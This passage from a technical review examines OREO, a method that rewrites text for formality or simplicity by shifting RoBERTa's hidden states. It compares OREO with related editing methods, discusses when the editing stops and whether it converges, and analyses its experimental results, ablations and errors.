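With one extra mask, as in the experiments, the gap would have four positions, just enough for "is novel. You".

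### Moving the blank instead of its surroundings

TIGS also uses gradients to fill gaps, but it moves the vectors of the blanks themselves. It works with left-to-right models and has no target attribute. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the whole text, so it searches for the words that fit best.

Each blank starts with the vector of a real word, and a gradient step shifts this vector to lower the loss. The shifted vector usually matches no word in the vocabulary, so the algorithm tries each of the words with the nearest vectors, about 1% of the vocabulary, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It handles one blank at a time and goes over all the blanks for up to 50 rounds. For gaps of unknown length, Liu and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several lengths and ranking the results.

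TIGS is slow, but it evaluates every candidate word in the complete sentence before accepting it, whereas OREO accepts the words to which the LM head assigns the highest probability and evaluates only the finished replacement.

### How the surrounding states preserve meaning

Self-attention spreads information about each word to the others, so deleting a word does not delete everything the network has computed about it. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, measured how much of this information remains in the other words' vectors. They gave BERT five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained probes to predict properties of one word from the last-layer vector of another. From any word's vector, the probes predicted with high accuracy whether the subject was singular or plural and whether it was animate, but they predicted its gender correctly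 only about 75% of the time. Probes trained to identify the exact word from 30 options did far better than chance but were well below 100% accuracy.

So the surrounding states preserve a word's general features better than its identity. In the example, they probably still encode that someone praised the work, but encode the specific praise less clearly. This is an extrapolation, since Klafka and Ettinger did not test for praise or tone and used BERT without fine-tuning. It agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that their outputs had less in common with human rewrites when the model filled the gaps without the stored states.

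The stored states probably also reflect the tone of the deleted words. If the vector for "should" reflects that "dope" came before it, it may also reflect that "dope" is slang, which would make the model more likely to produce slang again. The gradient step has to counteract this.

OREO gives the model only indirect access to the deleted words, but other methods provide them directly. Felix keeps them in the input between two markers, which Mallinson and colleagues found significantly improved the accuracy of the insertions. *LSBert* (Qiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaces difficult words with simpler ones by giving BERT the original sentence next to a copy with the difficult word masked. For "perched" in "the cat perched on the mat", the top suggestions are "sat", "seated" and "hopped". Compared with substitutes chosen by people on three test sets, the suggestions had F1 scores, which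 combine precision and recall, of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.22. When BERT was given only the masked sentence, the scores were 0.22, 0.20 and 0.16.

Editing one span per round also protects the meaning, because the rest of the sentence stays in place and limits what can plausibly fill the gap. Masking two spans at once would leave less context for each, and the replacements could clash, as "ice" and "chips" do.

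### Where meaning is lost

No part of OREO directly measures whether the new words mean the same as the old ones. The attribute head scores the attribute, and the LM head scores how well a word fits its surroundings. Even the showcase example changes the meaning slightly, from "excellent" to "new".

A much worse error occurred when OREO simplified a sentence about a deportation program under President Eisenhower and changed "critics of the program" to "some supporters of the program". Li and colleagues attribute this to language models' well-documented insensitivity to negation. In *What BERT is not* (2019), BERT's top two completions for "A robin is a" were "bird" and "robin", and adding "not" only swapped their order. RoBERTa does somewhat better. *Life after BERT* (2022) found that RoBERTa-large changed its prediction in 33% of such cases, more than the other models tested. The problem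 persists, although *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports that further training on two tasks designed for negation improved BERT and RoBERTa on nine benchmarks.

But "critics" contains no negation. A more likely cause is that critics and supporters occur in very similar sentences, so the surrounding hidden states may not clearly distinguish the two words. Negation could explain why the rest of the sentence did not prevent the error. These people called the program's conditions "anything but humane", which a model that handles negation badly might treat as praise.

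The same output shows how errors can build up. OREO also turned the "deportation program" into a "school program", and "humane" into "for children". Each round starts from the latest version of the text, and no step compares it with the source. It is plausible that "deportation" became "school" first, which made "for children" a natural choice, but Li and colleagues do not report the order of the edits.

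In formality transfer, OREO sometimes adds a negation. It rewrote "I'm just looking for the girl" as "I am not just looking for the girl", and "doesn't like you" as "does not not like you". The attribute head may have learned to treat "not" as a sign of formality because formal writers use "do not" where others use "don't". OREO also replaced a misspelled version of the proverb "actions speak louder than words" with "be patient!". When a user picked the span, it wrote "action speaks louder than verbal words", which is clumsy but keeps the meaning.

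To check meaning directly, Qiang and colleagues rank candidate words by five criteria, including how similar the vectors of the old and new words are. Removing this criterion slightly lowered the share of correct replacements, from 79% to 77% on one test set and from 44% to 40% on another. Comparing vectors would not reliably rule out "supporters", because words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors.

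## When the editing stops and whether it converges

A method that edits text through hidden states can repeatedly move a vector toward a higher attribute probability, or it can repeatedly rewrite the text. OREO repeats only the rewriting, taking a single gradient step in each round. Some older methods instead take many gradient steps on a single vector and write the text once, at the end.

We can often use calculus to show when a search over vectors converges, meaning that the vector approaches a fixed value. Calculus is of little use for a series of rewrites, which converges if the text stops changing, because a text can only change by whole tokens.

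### OREO's threshold and round limit

Li and colleagues tried values of the threshold δ from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose 0.3 for formality and 0.5 for simplicity. They capped the number of rounds at 4.

With a threshold of 0.3, OREO may stop at a text to which its own attribute head still assigns a 0.7 probability of being informal. OREO also checks the probability before it edits anything, so a source sentence that starts with a 0.35 probability of being formal comes back unchanged.

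Li and colleagues do not explain the choice. One plausible reason is that each extra round risks losing some of the meaning, so it can be better to stop early and accept a text that is only fairly formal. The exact value may also matter little. Neural classifiers often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, and if the attribute head does too, few texts will score between 0.3 and 0.5. For the simplicity attribute, the chosen threshold was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

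OREO limits the number of rounds "for efficiency", and the paper mentions that more rounds can improve results slightly but gives no figures. The limit also caps how much the editing can damage the text. OREO replaces at most four tokens per round, so it can replace at most 16 in total, and the text can grow by at most four tokens. This cap is loose, since the sentences in the simplification test average 23 words.

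### Which version OREO returns

When the loop ends, OREO returns the version with the highest attribute probability. If a text reached δ, this is always the newest version, since all the earlier ones were below δ. The selection therefore matters only when OREO runs out of rounds. It can then return any version, including the source if every edit lowered the probability, so the attribute head never gives the output a lower probability than the source.

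OREO does not consider content when it selects which version to return. If the probability is 0.24 after the first round and 0.25 after the fourth, OREO returns the fourth version, although the first has three fewer edits and has probably kept more of the meaning.

The published pseudocode leaves one detail unclear. It computes a text's probability at the start of the round that edits this text. Read literally, the text from the fourth round never gets a score, because no fifth round follows. Suppose that the versions would have these probabilities:

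| Version | Source | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "formal" | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

OREO returns the version from round 4 if it scores the last text; otherwise it returns the one from round 2 and discards the last two edits. Under the literal reading, the loop would also have to compare a new text's probability with the threshold δ before computing that probability. A working program probably scores each text as soon as it is complete, which takes one more pass through the network at the end.

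### Why the rounds may never reach the threshold

If λ is small enough, the gradient step raises the attribute head's probability for the moved hidden states. But the new text may not score higher than the old one, because the LM head picks the most probable words, which need not be the most formal ones, and they replace only one span. OREO continues from the new text even if its score is lower.

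A given text always leads to the same span, gradient and new words, and so to the same next text. If the LM head fills the gap with the words that were there before, the text will not change in any later round. OREO can also alternate between two texts that each lead to the other. RoBERTa limits the length of a text, so the number of possible texts is finite. Without a round limit, OREO would therefore either reach δ or eventually repeat a text and cycle forever.

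One remedy is to reject any edit that lowers the probability, so the scores never fall. But after a rejection, OREO would propose the same edit to the same text again, so it would also have to try the second-best span or other words. Even then, it could get stuck below δ at a text that no single edit improves.

Li and colleagues mention older methods that propose random edits and accept or reject each one. With a suitable acceptance rule, such a sampler has a known limiting distribution, but it has to evaluate many candidates.

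### Counting steps with a linear classifier

A search over vectors is easier to analyse. Take the linear classifier from the earlier example, with P = σ(w·h), but let w have length 1. A normalised step of size λ then raises the log-odds by exactly λ. If the search starts at probability p₀ and stops at δ, the number of steps is

n = ⌈(log(δ/(1 − δ)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))) / λ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With p₀ = 0.02 and δ = 0.3, the log-odds have to rise from −3.89 to −0.85, a difference of 3.04. With λ = 1.6, this takes 3.04/1.6 = 1.9 steps, so two:

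| Steps | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2.29 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 0.92 |

Reaching a threshold of 0.5 would take a third step, which would overshoot to 0.71. With steps this long, the threshold only roughly determines where the search ends.

The count does not predict how many rounds OREO needs, because OREO never takes a second step from the same hidden states. Replacing "dope" could raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.6 in one round, or barely change it if the attribute head responds mainly to the sentence's missing punctuation.

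### A search with shrinking steps

Wang, Hua and Wan (2019) used a search of this kind in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*. Their model is an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a text into a latent vector z and a decoder turns the vector back into text. They train a classifier on these vectors and keep it fixed during editing. To edit a text, they look for a vector near z that the classifier assigns to the target attribute. They don't try to separate content from attribute, which are mixed in z.

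Their algorithm, Fast-Gradient-Iterative-Modification, has an inner and an outer loop:

1. Take the smallest weight α from a list of trial weights.
2. Move z against the gradient of the classifier's loss. The length of this step is α times the length of the gradient.
3. If the classifier's output is within a tolerance t of the target value, stop and decode the vector.
4. Otherwise, multiply the weight by a decay factor γ, which is less than 1, and take another step.
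5. If the trial runs out of steps, go back to the original vector and start again with the next larger weight.

Trying small weights first favours small edits, which are more likely to preserve the content. The decay keeps each trial from wandering off. Step number k + 1 has length αγᵏ‖∇ℒ‖, and no gradient is longer than some number G. The distance between the first and last vectors can't exceed the sum of all the steps, so after n steps

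‖z_n − z_0‖ ≤ αG(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = αG(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) < αG/(1 − γ)

The closed form follows from multiplying the sum by 1 − γ, which cancels every term except 1 and γⁿ. If no later gradient is longer than the first, αG is the length of the first step. The total movement is then less than that length divided by 1 − γ, however long the search runs. With γ = 0.9, the vector moves less than ten times the length of the first step.

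This condition on the gradients is needed because the algorithm, unlike OREO, does not divide the gradient by its length. The condition holds for a linear classifier because the gradient shrinks as P rises. In a deeper classifier, the vector could enter a region where the gradient is much longer than at the start.

Because of the bound, a trial with a small weight will fail even with unlimited steps if the target is too far away, so the algorithm needs several weights. For the linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1, a starting probability of 0.02, a decay of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the search must reach a probability of 0.9, which requires a movement of 6.1.

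| Trial weight | First step | Bound on the movement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 9.8 | Levels off at a probability of about 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 19.6 | Reaches 0.90 after 11 steps |

The first trial fails even though the bound would allow it to succeed. Its steps shrink because of the decay and because the gradient is shorter at higher probabilities, so the vector stops well short of the bound. OREO has no comparable bound. It limits the shifts to λ per round, but the hidden states of the rewritten text can be arbitrarily far from those of the source, because even one new word can change them a great deal.

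On Yelp reviews, Wang and colleagues report 95.4% accuracy on the target sentiment, a BLEU of 24.6 and a perplexity of 46.2. They also show how the output changes with the weight, as evidence that users can control the strength of the edit. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the idea of a degree of transfer was well grounded, given how complex language is, and asked how the fixed classifier could remain the right one as z changes. The second question is serious because the classifier was trained on vectors the encoder produced, and the search moves z away from them. Limiting how far z moves helps only if the classifier is still reliable at that distance.

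### Adding a term for content

In *Revision in Continuous Space*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran a similar search but included the content in the loss. Their model is a variational autoencoder, whose training leaves few gaps between the vectors. Nearby vectors should therefore decode to similar sentences, and a vector moved by the search should still decode to a plausible one.

They train two kinds of predictor on the latent vector. Attribute predictors estimate properties such as sentiment or length, and a content predictor estimates which words the decoded sentence will contain. The update uses both:

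z ← z − η(∇ℒ_attr + λ_c ∇ℒ_content)

Here η is the step size and λ_c is the weight on the content loss. For sentiment, the content loss can cover only the source's nouns, since a negative review's adjectives have to change. The search stops when the attribute predictor's confidence exceeds a threshold β or after T rounds. The model then decodes the vector once.

The attribute loss alone keeps falling as the vector moves further out, but with the content term added, the search can settle at a point where the two gradients cancel. If the confidence at that point is below β, more steps will not help, and the search continues until it reaches the limit T. A larger λ_c makes this more likely, which fits the results of Liu and colleagues. When they doubled λ_c from 0.05 to 0.1, accuracy on Yelp fell from 93.4% to 88.7%, while the share of the source's nouns in the output rose from 68.6% to 73.6%.

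They report three settings that differ in λ_c and β. Seven people rated the outputs for 50 sentences, and an output counted as successful if it scored at least 3 out of 5 on sentiment, content and fluency.

| Setting (Yelp) | Accuracy | Nouns kept | Perplexity | Successful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on content | 88.2% | 77.4% | 26.5 | 66% |
| Balanced | 92.3% | 69.3% | 18.3 | 72% |
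| Emphasis on style | 95.7% | 61.5% | 20.6 | 60% |
| Human rewrites | 91.8% | 78.5% | 76.9 | 78% |

The setting with the highest accuracy had the fewest successful outputs, so pushing the attribute further made people judge the edits worse. But the gap between 72% and 60% is only six sentences, and on Amazon product reviews the setting that emphasized style did best, with 50% against 42% and 40%. The experiment also does not show the effect of β alone, because λ_c and β changed together.

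One source sentence reads "we sit down and we got some really slow and lazy service". The balanced setting turned it into "we sat down the street and had some really nice and fast service", which keeps the topic but adds a street. With the emphasis on style, the model wrote "we really sit down and the service and food were great", although the source does not mention food.

Fan, Li and Wei (2022), in *Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning*, consider the benefit of the content predictor trivial. The original results support this only in part, because the predictor helped preserve the words it covers but did little for the others. The version for nouns raised the share of nouns kept from 43.4% to 68.6%, but it raised the overlap of all words only from 33.2% to 35.7% and worsened perplexity from 12.6 to 19.8.

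### When the vector passes the test but the text fails

Wang et al. and Liu et al. stop editing when their classifiers label the vector as having the target attribute, whereas OREO stops when the text has it. These two tests can give different results, even with the same classifier.

One cause is that many vectors decode to the same words. Suppose the LM head gives "dope" a probability of 0.5 and "excellent" 0.2, and the gradient step changes these to 0.4 and 0.35. The attribute head may now give the moved states a much higher probability of being formal, but the most probable word is still "dope", so the text is no more formal. But a slightly longer step could make "excellent" the most probable word, which could raise the text's score far above that of the moved states.

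A second cause is that OREO's gradient step moves the hidden states of the whole text, while only one span of the text changes. If a sentence contains "dope" in one place and "u" in another, the moved states may pass the threshold even though the new text still contains one of the two.

The classifier can also mislabel the moved vector. Fan and colleagues point out that searching for a vector with a classifier's gradient is much like an adversarial attack on that classifier. The search may find a vector that the classifier labels positive but that decodes to a negative sentence. They replace the usual classifier with one that compares the vector with several labelled sentences of each style, which they found harder to fool. They also train the autoencoder to place sentences with similar content but different styles close together, so that a short move is enough to change the style.

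Liu and colleagues best measured the disagreement between the sentiment predictor and the decoded text. They first trained the predictor on latent vectors labelled with the sentiment of the source sentences. They then sampled random vectors, decoded them, labelled the resulting sentences with a separate classifier, and retrained the predictor on these labels, so that it learned the sentiment of the text a vector produces. Retraining raised the accuracy of the edits from 88.3% to 93.1%, with almost no change in word overlap. At least some of the earlier failures must therefore have come from vectors that passed the predictor's test but decoded to text with the wrong sentiment.

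OREO avoids this problem by scoring the finished text after every step, which requires another pass through the network. The attribute head can still give a faulty text a high score. For example, a doubled "not" may raise the formality score of a real sentence just as it would raise the score of a moved vector, and OREO would then stop and return the faulty sentence.

### Stopping when the loss stops falling

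Some searches have no threshold. Plug-and-play language models (PPLM), a method for steering left-to-right models, takes a fixed number of steps. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) uses a patience rule, ending the search when the loss has not improved for a certain number of steps.

Tucker and colleagues edited BERT's hidden states to find out whether the model uses grammatical structure to predict a masked word, and the results suggest that it does. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling", the blank could be "was" or "were", depending on whether the woman saw only the boy or both of them. The researchers trained probes to predict the sentence's structure from the hidden states, then edited the states to make the probes predict one structure or the other. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each number, with a learning rate of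 0.0001. They stopped after 5,000 updates in a row without improvement. In brief tests, limits from 50 to 5,000 updates gave similar results.

They preferred this rule to a loss threshold or a fixed number of updates because it does not depend on the task. A threshold has to suit the scale of the loss, which differs between probes, while the patience rule only requires the loss to level off. The long wait was also practical, since one search took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card, and less than a second per search on average when they ran 80 at once.

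The rule suits their probes because these predict numbers, such as the distance between two words in a grammatical tree. Once the predictions match the desired distances, the loss can't fall further. With a linear head, OREO's loss can always fall further. In the example with λ = 1.6, it would level off only when the computer rounded it to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens after about 13 steps, when the vector has moved 20.8 units, compared with 3.2 at the threshold of 0.3. A patience rule would therefore allow the large changes that Li and colleagues wanted to avoid.

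Tucker and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to change the encoded structure as fully as possible and then observe the model's predictions. They did not have to turn the states back into a sentence with the same meaning, so moving them too far was less of a problem.

### What more steps can achieve

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, give detailed evidence on how the number of steps affects a search over vectors. They tried to reconstruct a text from the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2 small, a left-to-right model. They were concerned about privacy, since some services send hidden states over a network in place of the text. But their search has the same basic problem as editing, because it moves a vector and then has to turn it into a word.

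The algorithm recovers one token at a time. It starts with an arbitrary word vector and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's hidden state at this position matches the known one, or until it has taken K steps. It then finds the C vocabulary words with the nearest vectors and tests them in order of distance. It returns the first word that reproduces the known hidden state, or the nearest word if none does.

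On ten-token texts from the web, the share of perfect reconstructions rose from about 14% with 250 steps to 84% with 2,000, and most of the improvement came before 1,000 steps. In the run with 2,000 steps, for tokens that the algorithm got right, the correct word was typically among the very nearest before step 300. For the 26 tokens that it got wrong, the typical search never came close to the correct word. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that these tokens need a longer list of candidates and that more steps would not help.

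The two findings are compatible because a reconstruction counts as perfect only if all ten tokens are right. A few slow tokens can therefore spoil many texts, and a larger budget gives them time to become correct, though it does not fix the hard tokens. When Słowikowski and Majewski raised the list length C from 2,000 to 10,000 and the number of steps K from 1,000 to 2,000, perfect reconstructions rose from 66.9% to 97.5%. They attribute the gain to the longer list, but the extra steps probably account for about half of it, since 2,000 steps with the shorter list already gave 84%. The conclusion about the hard tokens rests on a small sample and on a schedule that shrinks the step size toward zero by the end of the run.

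Some searches reached a nearly perfect match and still produced the wrong word. Most errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their vectors lie close together, so a tiny remaining error is enough to select a neighbouring token instead.

Słowikowski and Majewski also ran an existing program, SIPIT, which tests a real word after every step and stops as soon as one fits. It reconstructed all of the same 100 texts perfectly and took 0.65 seconds per token. Their own algorithm took 30.6 seconds in its most accurate setting and reconstructed 96% of the texts. This gives some support to OREO's choice to write and test real text after every gradient step. The support is limited because reconstruction has one correct answer, which the program can identify with certainty, while an edit has many acceptable outcomes and OREO tests them only with an attribute head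 that can be wrong.

The hard tokens resemble the texts at which OREO gets stuck. If the LM head keeps putting the same words back into the gap, further rounds will do the same. OREO would have a better chance if it tried the second-best span or used the attribute head to compare several replacements. Li and colleagues did not test either change.

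## What the experiments on formality and simplification found

Li and colleagues tested OREO on making informal sentences formal and complex sentences simpler. On their main measure for each task, it scored higher than every system they compared it with. But steering the hidden states accounts for only part of its lead on formality, and no experiment shows how much it contributes to simplification.

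### Formality

The formality test uses GYAFC, a corpus of informal sentences from Yahoo Answers with formal versions that people wrote. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the unpaired sentences about family and relationships. They added 880,000 sentences other researchers had automatically extracted from the same domain, because informal text differs so much from RoBERTa's original training data. Li and colleagues do not mention giving this extra text to the competing systems.

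All five competing methods also work without paired sentences. BLEU measures overlap with the human rewrites, and formality is the share of outputs that a separate classifier labels as formal.

| System | BLEU | Formality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossAlign | 4.77 | 75.9 | 8.98 |
| StyleEmbedded | 8.71 | 28.3 | 13.32 |
| MultiDec | 14.04 | 21.32 | 16.93 |
| UnsupMT | 37.36 | 76.88 | 50.28 |
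| MASKER | 47.73 | 58.86 | 52.71 |
| OREO | 57.63 | 80.71 | 67.24 |
| Human rewrites | 100.0 | 95.20 | 97.49 |

OREO beats the best competitor on each score, by 3.8 points on formality and 9.9 on BLEU. UnsupMT, which learns to translate between styles from sentence pairs that it generates itself, produces outputs that are almost as formal as OREO's but overlap much less with the human rewrites. MASKER has the second-highest BLEU, but the classifier labels fewer than 60% of its outputs as formal. The classifier labels about one in five of OREO's outputs as informal, compared with one in twenty human rewrites.

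The comparison has no row for unchanged input, which makes the BLEU scores hard to interpret. An informal sentence already shares many words with its formal version. Kim, Du and colleagues (2022) measured a BLEU of 28 for unedited sentences on a formality test built from GYAFC, in *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit*. Their test set differs from the one used for OREO, so subtracting 28 from OREO's 57.63 wouldn't show exactly how much its edits contributed, but some of its score certainly comes from words it left unchanged.

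MASKER may also have been at a disadvantage because OREO could edit each sentence up to four times, while Malmi and colleagues designed MASKER to edit a single span. They tried repeated passes, but these slightly lowered its accuracy on their own tasks. Li and colleagues do not say how many passes they ran, but in all four MASKER outputs they print, only one short stretch of the sentence has changed. One of the source sentences contains "psycho", "cuz", "u" and "kno", so a single edit could not have made it formal.

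### What counts as formal

A formality score of 80.71 also depends on how the corpus defines formal language. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the "formal" sentences in GYAFC are merely casual. A conventional classifier labelled 91.1% of them formal. The researchers then had GPT-4o check a sample of 1,000 for features such as hedging, passive constructions and nouns in place of verbs, and only 98 met these stricter criteria.

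Plenty of good formal prose would fail this standard, but human ratings from the corpus's creators also suggest that the formal rewrites are only slightly formal. They averaged 0.38 on a scale from −3 to 3. The people who wrote them had mostly removed slang, misspellings and contractions, so OREO's score mainly reflects how well it does the same. Its showcase output, "Your work is novel. You should publish it!", would probably count as casual under the stricter criteria because it addresses the reader directly.

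A newer model had the same problem. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano on GYAFC, it scored an F1 of 0.06 at making informal sentences formal by their definition. Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset they built to fit that definition raised the score to 0.88. So a larger model in OREO's place would probably learn the same weak notion of formality from GYAFC.

### Human ratings

Li and colleagues also had six annotators with advanced linguistic training rate 80 outputs from OREO, 80 from MASKER and 80 human rewrites. Two annotators scored each sentence from 1 to 4 without knowing its source.

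| | MASKER | OREO | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 2.74 | 3.42 | 3.69 |
| Meaning preserved | 2.94 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Fluency | 3.31 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

OREO closes about 70% of the gap between MASKER and the human rewrites on formality, half of the gap on meaning and a fifth on fluency. Its leads over MASKER on formality and meaning are statistically significant (p < 0.01). Li and colleagues treat the two systems as equally fluent and attribute this to both using RoBERTa to generate the new words.

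These ratings are valuable because they do not depend on a RoBERTa classifier or on word overlap. Their main weakness is that the budget covered only one competitor, so no one rated UnsupMT, whose automatic formality score was much closer to OREO's. Li and colleagues also give little evidence of agreement between annotators, reporting a positive correlation between their ratings (p < 0.1) but not its strength.

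### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues then ran four altered versions of OREO on the formality test.

| Version | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Full OREO | 57.63 | 80.71 |
| Stored states left unmoved | 56.47 | 67.94 |
| Random noise in place of the gradient | 56.55 | 69.14 |
| Infilling without the stored states | 55.50 | 69.67 |
| Random spans | 45.30 | 55.03 |

One version omits the gradient step to measure its effect. It chooses spans as usual and stores the hidden states of the complete sentence, but does not shift them. Formality falls by 12.8 points and BLEU by 1.2, so the gradient step makes the text considerably more formal without reducing its overlap with the human rewrites.

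Replacing the gradient with random noise gives almost the same result as not moving the hidden states, so an arbitrary disturbance is not enough. This is expected, because a random step is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

Filling the gap without the stored states removes both the gradient step and the traces of the deleted words, so the 11-point drop in formality is unsurprising. BLEU drops by only 2.1 points, although the states were stored mainly to preserve content. In a short summary of their paper, Li and colleagues still list as a key finding that filling the gap from hidden states "helps preserve content".

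Comparing this version with the one that stores the states unmoved is a cleaner test of the stored states, since neither has a gradient step. Storing the states raises BLEU by 1.0 point and lowers formality by 1.7 points, as would be expected if the states preserve both the meaning and the tone of the deleted words. But the differences are small enough to be chance. With GYAFC's roughly 2,500 test pairs, a formality score near 70% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. BLEU may also understate the benefit, since a single wrong noun hardly lowers it.

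Choosing spans at random lowers the scores most, by 25.7 points for formality and 12.3 for BLEU. A random choice often leaves the slang in place and replaces a word that didn't need changing. With random spans, OREO scores below MASKER on both measures, even though it still moves the hidden states. So choosing the right words to replace matters about twice as much for formality as the gradient step does. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and Li and colleagues did not try OREO with another sensible way of choosing spans, such as MASKER's.

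The gradient step that optimises the hidden states explains only part of OREO's lead over MASKER, though the OREO paper takes that lead as proof that the step is necessary. In the ablation without it, OREO still beats MASKER by 8.7 points of BLEU and 9.1 of formality. The step accounts for a little over half of the lead on formality (12.8 of 21.9 points) and about an eighth of the lead on BLEU. The rest could come from the extra rounds, the choice of spans, writing the new words in order or the additional training text.

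### Speed

One round of OREO takes 0.12 seconds per sentence on average, compared with 4.18 seconds for MASKER, which runs the model many times to choose a span. Four rounds take about half a second. The gap would narrow on hardware that can do MASKER's runs in parallel.

Li and colleagues suggest training an ordinary rewriting model on OREO's outputs to make editing even faster. They did not try this, but Malmi and colleagues trained one on MASKER's outputs, and it scored higher than MASKER. On Yelp reviews, accuracy on the target sentiment rose from 40.9% to 49.6% and BLEU from 14.5 to 15.3. Malmi and colleagues think the new model did better because it could insert only 500 common phrases, which kept it from copying MASKER's stranger replacements.

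### Simplification

For simplification, Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 269,000 sentences from Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for students in different grades. They tested OREO on Newsela-Turk, which Maddela, Alva-Manchego and Xu (2020) introduced in *Controllable Text Simplification with Explicit Paraphrasing*. Newsela-Turk has 500 complex sentences, each with four simplifications by crowd workers.

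Maddela and colleagues wanted to test paraphrasing, so they selected sentences that the Newsela editors had simplified without splitting them or changing their length much. This selection suits OREO, which replaces short spans and can't restructure a sentence. The first four competitors below were trained on paired sentences, but UNTS was not. The last row, which scores human simplifications, comes from Maddela and colleagues because Li and colleagues don't report those scores.

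| System | Add | Keep | Delete | SARI | Words per sentence | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 0.0 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 12.8 |
| Transformer-BERT | 3.3 | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| EditNTS | 1.6 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 37.4 | 16.9 | 9.5 |
| Hybrid-NG | 2.8 | 57.0 | 54.8 | 38.2 | 21.6 | 10.7 |
| ControlTextSimp | 3.4 | 63.1 | 56.6 | 41.0 | 22.2 | 11.5 |
| UNTS | 1.5 | 60.5 | 57.7 | 39.9 | 22.0 | 11.2 |
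| OREO | 2.3 | 69.4 | 64.0 | 45.2 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Human simplifications | 44.8 | 68.3 | 73.9 | 62.3 | 23.8 | 11.1 |

OREO has the highest SARI of any system, 4.2 points above ControlTextSimp, the model that Maddela and colleagues built. Each of SARI's three parts contributes a third of its own difference to the lead:

(−1.1 + 6.3 + 7.4) / 3 = 4.2

OREO's lead comes entirely from keeping and deleting words. It is worse than ControlTextSimp at adding words, and the human simplifications score almost twenty times as high as OREO on additions.

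When OREO replaces a word, SARI counts the old word as deleted and the new one as added. A high delete score with a low add score therefore suggests that OREO often replaces the same words as the crowd workers did, but with different substitutes. Some of these substitutes may be good, since SARI gives credit only for words that appear in one of the four references, but others are clearly wrong. Li and colleagues did not have people rate the simplifications, so the number of each is unknown.

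The grade level falls only from 12.8 to 11.4, and the sentences get slightly longer. The Flesch-Kincaid formula behind this number considers only the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Solving for syllables per word gives about 1.64 for the input, 1.51 for OREO and 1.48 for the human simplifications. So OREO uses shorter words than the input, and even the human simplifications lowered the grade level by only 1.7 on this test. Transformer-BERT reaches a much lower grade level by cutting and splitting sentences, but its words are slightly longer than OREO's, at 1.54 syllables.

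Replacing a word with a shorter one can improve a text's grade level even when it changes the meaning. One of OREO's worst errors, changing "deportation program" to "school program", improves the grade level because "school" has three fewer syllables than "deportation".

OREO's margin over ControlTextSimp also depends on ControlTextSimp's settings, which include the share of words to copy. With splitting switched off, ControlTextSimp scored 39.0, 41.0 and 40.6 at three copying rates, and with its standard settings it scored 38.1. Li and colleagues compared OREO with the best of these, which was a fair choice. They leave out two other measures that Maddela and colleagues report, the share of new words and the share of sentences returned unchanged, so it is unclear how cautious OREO is. At its best setting, ControlTextSimp produced 10.4% new words and returned 4.2% of sentences unchanged, compared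 with 24.1% and zero for the human simplifications.

The ablation did not cover simplification, so it is unclear how much moving the hidden states contributes to OREO's result on this task. Choosing good spans could account for most of the result.

### Errors and edits guided by a user

Li and colleagues show several outputs in which OREO corrected the style but damaged the sentence. "They bother U all day long" became "They bother me constantly all day long", which changes who is being bothered. The sentence with "psycho" and "cuz" became "it will not even seem awkward you two have known each other", which has better spelling but lacks a word for "because".

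They are most impressed by a simplification that changed "a think tank based in seattle" to "a group that studies people in seattle". This is a reasonable attempt at explaining a think tank, but the original does not say that the group studies people, and the new phrase places those people, rather than the group, in Seattle.

In other errors, OREO added an unnecessary word when it expanded a contraction. It changed "haven't tried" to "have not even tried" and "I don't know" to "I do not really know", and it similarly doubled the "not" in "does not not like you". RoBERTa splits a contraction like "haven't" into two tokens, and OREO adds one mask, which leaves three positions to fill when "have not" needs only two. The model should predict a blank for the third, but it may have inserted a word instead. Li and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, which would be easy to test by leaving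 out the extra mask.

Some of these errors disappear when a person chooses the spans. Li and colleagues show nine sentences in which a user selected a phrase, OREO replaced it, and the user could then select another. In the sentence with the doubled "not", the first attempt changed nothing, the second produced "does not appear to like you", and two more refined the rest. In another sentence, one edit produced "find the strength courage" and the next reduced it to "find the courage".

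The user can choose where the text changes but not the new words, so the edit can still introduce errors. "See if she will accompany you" became "Inquire her if she will accompany you", and "do not sell ur self" became "do not sell yourself to him", although the source doesn't mention a buyer. Li and colleagues hand-picked the nine sentences and did not measure how often a user's help improves the result or how much effort it takes.

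### Later work

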